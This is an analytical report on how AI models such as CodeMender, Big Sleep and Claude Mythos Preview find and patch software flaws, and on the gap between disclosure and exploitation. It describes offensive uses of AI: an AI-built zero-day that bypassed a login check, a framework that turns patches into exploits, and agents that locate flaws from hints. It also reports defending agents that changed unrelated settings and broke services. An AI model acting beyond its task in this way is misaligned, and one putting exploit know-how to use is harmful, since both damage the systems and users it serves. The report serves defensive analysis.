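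CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole class of flaw becomes harmless, which is the remedy Anderson proposed in 2001. Google used it to add automatic memory checks to parts of libwebp, an image library. Attackers had earlier used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking anything, and Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made that flaw unexploitable. This is more valuable than another patch because it covers flaws nobody has found yet.

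In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Projects in C and C++ can now receive a proposed patch along with the report of a memory flaw (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Google's engineers were still reviewing the patches, a step the company described as temporary.

### Agents that attack and defend at once

*Cybersecurity AI*, cited earlier as evidence against an attacker's advantage, shows how much the definition of a successful defence matters. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

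| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

In the first two rows, defence looks nearly twice as successful as attack, and the difference is statistically significant. It disappears in the third row because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep the service fully available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that had been working. The researchers told attacking agents not to knock out or destroy their targets, but counted a break-in as a success without requiring the service to stay up.

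The remaining gap is 4.3 percentage points in the attackers' favour, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 in the attackers', so either side could have a substantial advantage. The defenders also began with full administrator access while the attackers had only a network address, and people sometimes had to guide the agents. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the success rates are out of date.

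### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

By early 2026 AI was finding most of the new flaws in at least one important program. On 27 January, the developers of OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed, announced twelve new flaws in a security release. The security company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve, and the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its account with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). AISLE also received credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 identifiers. OpenSSL's developers had accepted these flaws as real, so the count is more reliable than a tool's own tally.

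In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the damage attackers could do with it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations early access to search their own software for flaws first. Google had argued for giving defenders this kind of lead. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

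Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after a month that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most of the details are secret until users have had time to install fixes, so outsiders cannot check the total.

Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. That rate depends not only on the model but also on how much money and staff time the partners spent searching.

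There is more public evidence about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for Mythos Preview and its other models:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
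| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 reported after outside review and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the project has released a fix |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidate flaws they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the programme gives priority to flaws that look serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the developers don't intend to fix. The total number of reported flaws fell between October and November, after Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent.

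Developers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws. In June, when the figures were even lower, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had explained in May that developers were still within the usual 90 days for preparing a fix, that it probably missed some patches, and that many volunteer developers were overloaded. By November, the 90-day period was a much weaker explanation, at least for the older reports.

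Part of the delay occurs before flaws reach developers. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than had gone to developers after outside review. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had many confirmed flaws it lacked the capacity to report.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details. The fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real or serious. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the ledger with developers' judgements in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the developers, Claude had called 91.5 percent high or critical, and the developers 51.3 percent. Garrity also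 recalled that five reports to the developers of curl had turned out to be one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Earlier researchers tried to measure this kind of rediscovery, but these cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many flaws could have been rediscovered. They do show that leaving findings in a queue is risky, because if other defenders can find the same flaws in the meantime, attackers may be able to as well.

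### Software makers that search their own code

Companies that own their code have turned findings into patches much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In May, it reported that customers of its Claude Security tool, most of them fixing their own code, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available.

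Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Earlier that year, Google's AI agents found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. It could have let an attacker who had already taken over part of Chrome read files on the user's computer.

Chrome's developers now use AI at each stage of finding and fixing flaws. Automated triage removes duplicate reports and tries to reproduce each bug. One agent then proposes several fixes, another criticises them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Big Sleep and CodeMender also check code changes every day, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Google argued in 2024 for searching code before release, and that part of its argument has held up best.

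A count of fixed bugs doesn't measure how many remain or how many an attacker could have used. This count also comes from a company with an unusually large security staff. Even at Google, tools report far more flaws than people confirm. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a tool that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant verified more than 100 serious flaws in two days during one investigation, but over the ten months its work on web extensions and open-source projects led to only 12 public vulnerability identifiers, with about a dozen more in preparation.

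Google published a broader analysis of AI-found flaws in September 2026. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, these flaws are more likely than average to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. That would make them more useful to both attackers and defenders. But people may be pointing AI at the kinds of software where such flaws occur, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

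### Do repeated scans find fewer flaws?

The public evidence from 2026 mostly shows repeated searches of a program finding more flaws, because search tools have so far improved faster than patching has reduced the number of flaws left. If the supply of flaws in a program is limited, repeated searches should eventually find fewer as those flaws are patched.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how his students used earlier GPT models to search the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found about 300 flaws. A newspaper had reported that Mythos found 479. The students found about 600 after copying the way Mythos organised its search, and about 1,000 after then training their models on the properties of known flaws, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. Some of the apparent difference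 between models may therefore come from how the search is organised.

Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the earlier search had clearly not come close to finding them all. In 2024, Project Zero noted that years of fuzzing had brought one popular fuzzer to "a natural saturation point" on SQLite, yet Big Sleep still found a flaw there. A program can therefore still contain flaws long after a particular tool has stopped finding new ones.

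Chrome's numbers are harder to interpret. SecurityWeek reported in late July that the latest release had 370 security fixes, compared with an average of 536 for versions 149 and 150. The drop could reflect a shorter release cycle or a backlog that the developers had already cleared. Google also scans the same code several times because a model may find a flaw on one pass that it missed on another, so one scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

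Tony Anscombe, who reported the Arizona results for WeLiveSecurity, expects the discovery of flaws to peak once AI has worked through the backlog of old software, though he says this may be misplaced optimism. To test the idea, researchers would have to patch everything a tool finds, then run the same tool on the same code with the same effort. The Arizona figures don't test this because the students changed their tools between searches. A more immediate limit was that the students found flaws faster than they could research them, propose fixes and report them.

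## Are flaws fixed before attackers use them?

Often they are not. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and write patches, but organisations still take weeks to install the patches, and attackers have AI too.

Libicki and colleagues warned in 2015 that when a software maker discovers a flaw, its customers may at first become less safe. Attackers often learn of the flaw when the maker announces it, and can then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Some customers never install it. Careful customers test it first, because patches can break other software or introduce new flaws. Microsoft releases patches on one Tuesday a month, and attacks on the flaws they fix usually follow, on what is known as "Exploit Wednesday." By September 2014, researchers had found no victims of the Heartbleed flaw from before its patch was released, but many from afterwards.

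### Attacks rise after disclosure

Libicki and colleagues cite a study that measured this effect, Bilge and Dumitras's *Before We Knew It* (2012), which used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. Bilge and Dumitras checked when malicious files that exploit particular flaws first appeared on any of the computers. For the years 2008 to 2011, they found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most reached only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

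Attackers were already using all 18 flaws, and silence would have let them continue in secret, so the study doesn't show that disclosure was a mistake. The largest multiples are also partly due to small starting numbers.

RAND's warning applies most strongly to a flaw that only defenders know about, because announcing it gives attackers their first chance to exploit it. AI makes such cases more common, because defenders now find thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have missed for years.

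### Where the time goes

AI speeds up part of every step between finding a flaw and installing the patch, but each step also involves work that AI doesn't remove.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching code and triggering the flaw | Deciding which software is worth the cost of a search |
| Report | Writing a description and a test that reproduces the flaw | Reaching the right developers and keeping the flaw secret |
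| Triage | Removing duplicates and rerunning the test | Judging whether an attacker could really use the flaw |
| Repair | Proposing patches and running automatic checks | Expert review, since a patch can pass the checks and still be wrong |
| Release | Testing the new version | Waiting for a scheduled release date |
| Installation | Listing affected machines and starting updates | Testing with other software, agreeing downtime and restarting |

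Triage has become a bottleneck because AI makes reports of flaws easy to write, but somebody still has to check them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced curl and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to close their programmes for rewarding people who report flaws.

Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week to check reports of security flaws, and each report takes two hours. If 50 reports arrive and ten are real, the volunteer can check five that week and will confirm about one real flaw. The other nine wait, and no time is left to write a patch. If the senders removed the false reports first, the volunteer would confirm five real flaws in the same ten hours.

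Installing patches also depends heavily on people. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, describes companies that track flaws in spreadsheets and overlook some machines. He recommends giving every machine an owner and agreeing in advance when staff can shut it down. He also warns that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so patching the most severe flaws first, as organisations often do, is less reliable.

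The time taken to fix flaws was growing before the newest models appeared. Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches (2026), which uses data from 2025, found that the median organisation faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security. The average time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. If flaws arrive steadily, the number open at any moment is the rate of arrival multiplied by the time each stays open, so these two increases together would roughly double it.

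### Google's figure of 1.6 days

In 2026 Google's *AI Threat Defense*, a brochure for a security product of the same name, reported that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days. It cites a website called Zero Day Clock for these figures.

According to Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the site includes only flaws that attackers have demonstrably used, about 1.5 percent of all published flaws. For each one, it counts the days from publication in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to the first recorded exploitation. It groups the flaws by the year in their identifiers, drops the highest and lowest 5 percent of each group, and averages the rest.

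The first four columns below come from the site's May 2026 table. The last column is a calculation of the longest delay the site could have recorded by then.

| Year | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Average delay (days) | Longest delay possible by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 8.4 years |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 6.4 years |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 4.4 years |
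| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 2.4 years |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 1.4 years |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 months |

In Google's chart, the average for 2020 is 1.3 years. But attackers have had six years to exploit those flaws and only four months to exploit the most recent ones, so the recent average would be lower even if attackers hadn't changed. Suppose attackers always exploit half of the flaws immediately and the other half after two years. The true average is one year, but after four months only the immediate attacks have happened, so the measured average is zero. A fairer comparison would count, for every year, only exploitation recorded within four months of a flaw's publication.

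The older averages are probably also too high. The US government's list of exploited flaws began in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in January 2020 could appear to have taken 22 months to be exploited. Zero Day Clock tries to correct for this with dates from a database of exploits, but that can only help where the database has an earlier date.

The blogger Jericho (2026), who works on a rival commercial database called VulnDB, also pointed out in *Zero Day Clock* that the site gave two definitions, one that stops the clock when attackers use a flaw and one that stops it when an exploit becomes available. Jericho also found the publication date unreliable, because the database may list a flaw after the software maker discloses it. If a software maker discloses a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and the database lists it on 20 March, the site records an attack ten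 days before disclosure instead of nine days after.

Errors like this may partly explain why the site listed 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB listed 89. Google's own count, in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), is close to VulnDB's, with 78 exploited zero-days in 2024. It was 100 in 2023 and 90 in 2025, and the report describes the total as stabilising.

The 2026 average has also fluctuated. It was 1.6 days in March and 2.4 in May. By August it had apparently fallen to minus 23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*.

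But attackers do seem to have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a separate series from Google's threat analysts, in which the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative figure means attackers are using flaws before a patch is out, as Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*. Nearly all of the fall came by 2024, when AI agents were only beginning to find real zero-days, so AI can't explain much of it.

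The average can be minus 7 days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is minus 7, but users still have ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws. All these figures record the first known attack anywhere in the world. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks usually reach few computers before disclosure and many more after it, so prompt patching can still protect most users.

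### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login check in a popular system administration tool, though attackers would still have needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google alerted the tool's developers and says this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also helped, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

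Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google is highly confident that AI helped with both, and notes that the flaw was a logic error, a kind of flaw that language models can spot and fuzzing tends to miss.

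Attackers who can't find a flaw themselves may be able to identify it from the patch, which shows what the developers changed. Bilge and Dumitras noted that criminals were already doing this by 2012. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, November 2026) reported that Google had found an AI framework designed to do the same. The discovery doesn't show how often the framework works, but if it works reliably, every patch puts users at risk until they install it, even when no attacker knew of the flaw before.

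Keeping the patch secret until release may not be enough either. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, reported that his AI agents could find a flaw before its public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Developers often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, and a leaked hint used to reveal little. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy and the programmer Simon Willison, who concluded that open-source projects need new procedures. This is one expert's experience, and a less skilled person might not have succeeded, although the agents did the searching.

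Google's tone has changed since 2024, when it argued that finding flaws more effectively would help defenders more than attackers. DeSouza still expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but in April 2026 he called the transition "a critical window of risk", a warning similar to RAND's. He thinks the time between disclosure and attack had already largely disappeared, and that the greater danger now is the number of exploits defenders will face at once. He did not estimate how long this period would last.

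### Equipment that is hard to patch

Some organisations will struggle more than others during this period. The security chiefs whom Libicki and colleagues interviewed said small businesses often had no good options, and organisations that adopt defences late may not act until after an attack.

Even a rich organisation has machines that it can't easily update. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) singles out the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a network. These devices have to stay on, can't run ordinary detection software and keep few records of activity, and their owners often forget about them. In cases involving one backdoor, intruders remained for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of the break-in is gone by the time they look. That weakens the hope that defenders will catch an intruder at a later step.

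Hospital equipment and factory controls can be harder to patch. Their owners may need the manufacturer's help, and shutting them down can interrupt treatment or production. DeSouza advises a separate process for these devices, with other protections where patching isn't feasible.

### Ways to shorten or survive the patch gap

Automatic updates shorten the patch gap most directly, because nobody has to remember to install anything. DeSouza recommends them where possible for systems exposed to the internet. But he acknowledges a conflict, since attackers sometimes plant malicious code in the software libraries that programs depend on. An organisation that installs every new version immediately gets both the security fixes and any malicious code sooner.

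Project Glasswing gives some defenders a head start with powerful models, but small projects can miss out. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Madhavapeddy asking Glasswing to give the OCaml team access. The comment also summarises his other proposals, including developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and having network companies block attacks while users wait for a patch. The head start helps only if users install the fixes before it ends, and deSouza considers wider access to these models inevitable.

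Network segmentation works even against a zero-day. It divides a network into parts with strict controls between them, so an intruder who takes over one device can't easily reach the rest. DeSouza also suggests giving vital business processes a backup built on different technology, which would help when one flaw affects every copy of the main system. This costs more because the organisation has to maintain both.

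Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (July 2026) shows what fast patching requires by describing the company's own practice. Google runs automated patching around the clock, with people reviewing the work. Software detects and reverses patches that make a service worse. Google keeps a central record of which code it has scanned and with which model. It uses cheaper models for broad searches and the most capable ones for its riskiest software. It can also update core data-centre equipment in stages with little or no interruption.

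Organizations test patches slowly mainly because they fear breaking something, and being able to reverse a patch quickly addresses that fear. But updating in stages requires spare machines to carry the load, so a hospital with one scanner can't do it the way a company with thousands of interchangeable servers can, by taking a few out of service at a time. Google's paper, which also promotes its security product, gives no figures for how quickly Google installs patches or how often it has to reverse them.

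### How much of the harm is due to AI?

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. A group with suspected links to China had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm, and other attackers were getting illicit access to premium versions of commercial models. But Mandiant attributed the vast majority of break-ins in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures.

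That last finding suggests that most victims could have protected themselves without better ways of finding flaws. This is encouraging for organisations that already follow good practice, but much less so for the many that don't.

Even a steep rise in reported breaches wouldn't show what AI had contributed. Suppose a regulator usually receives 200 reports a month, or about 6.7 a day, and then receives 800 in 16 days, or 50 a day. The new rate is more than seven times the usual one.

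Some of the increase might not reflect more attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, and reports may arrive weeks after the attacks. If attacks did increase, the cause could be more criminals, better-organised criminals, or defenders falling further behind on patching.

These causes are easy to confuse in Verizon's data from 2025. Exploited flaws started 31 percent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Mandiant's investigators had already ranked exploits first for six years in a row, and they did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

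Google's brochure makes a similar leap. To show how fast AI-driven attacks are, it cites the time one criminal group takes to pass access to another, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the fall to closer cooperation, in which the first group now installs the second group's software during the original break-in.

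Google's accounts of particular attackers are better evidence of AI's role than a count of breaches, because they describe the tools the attackers used. To measure how much difference the tools made, investigators would need to know how often similar attackers without those tools succeed against equally well-patched targets.
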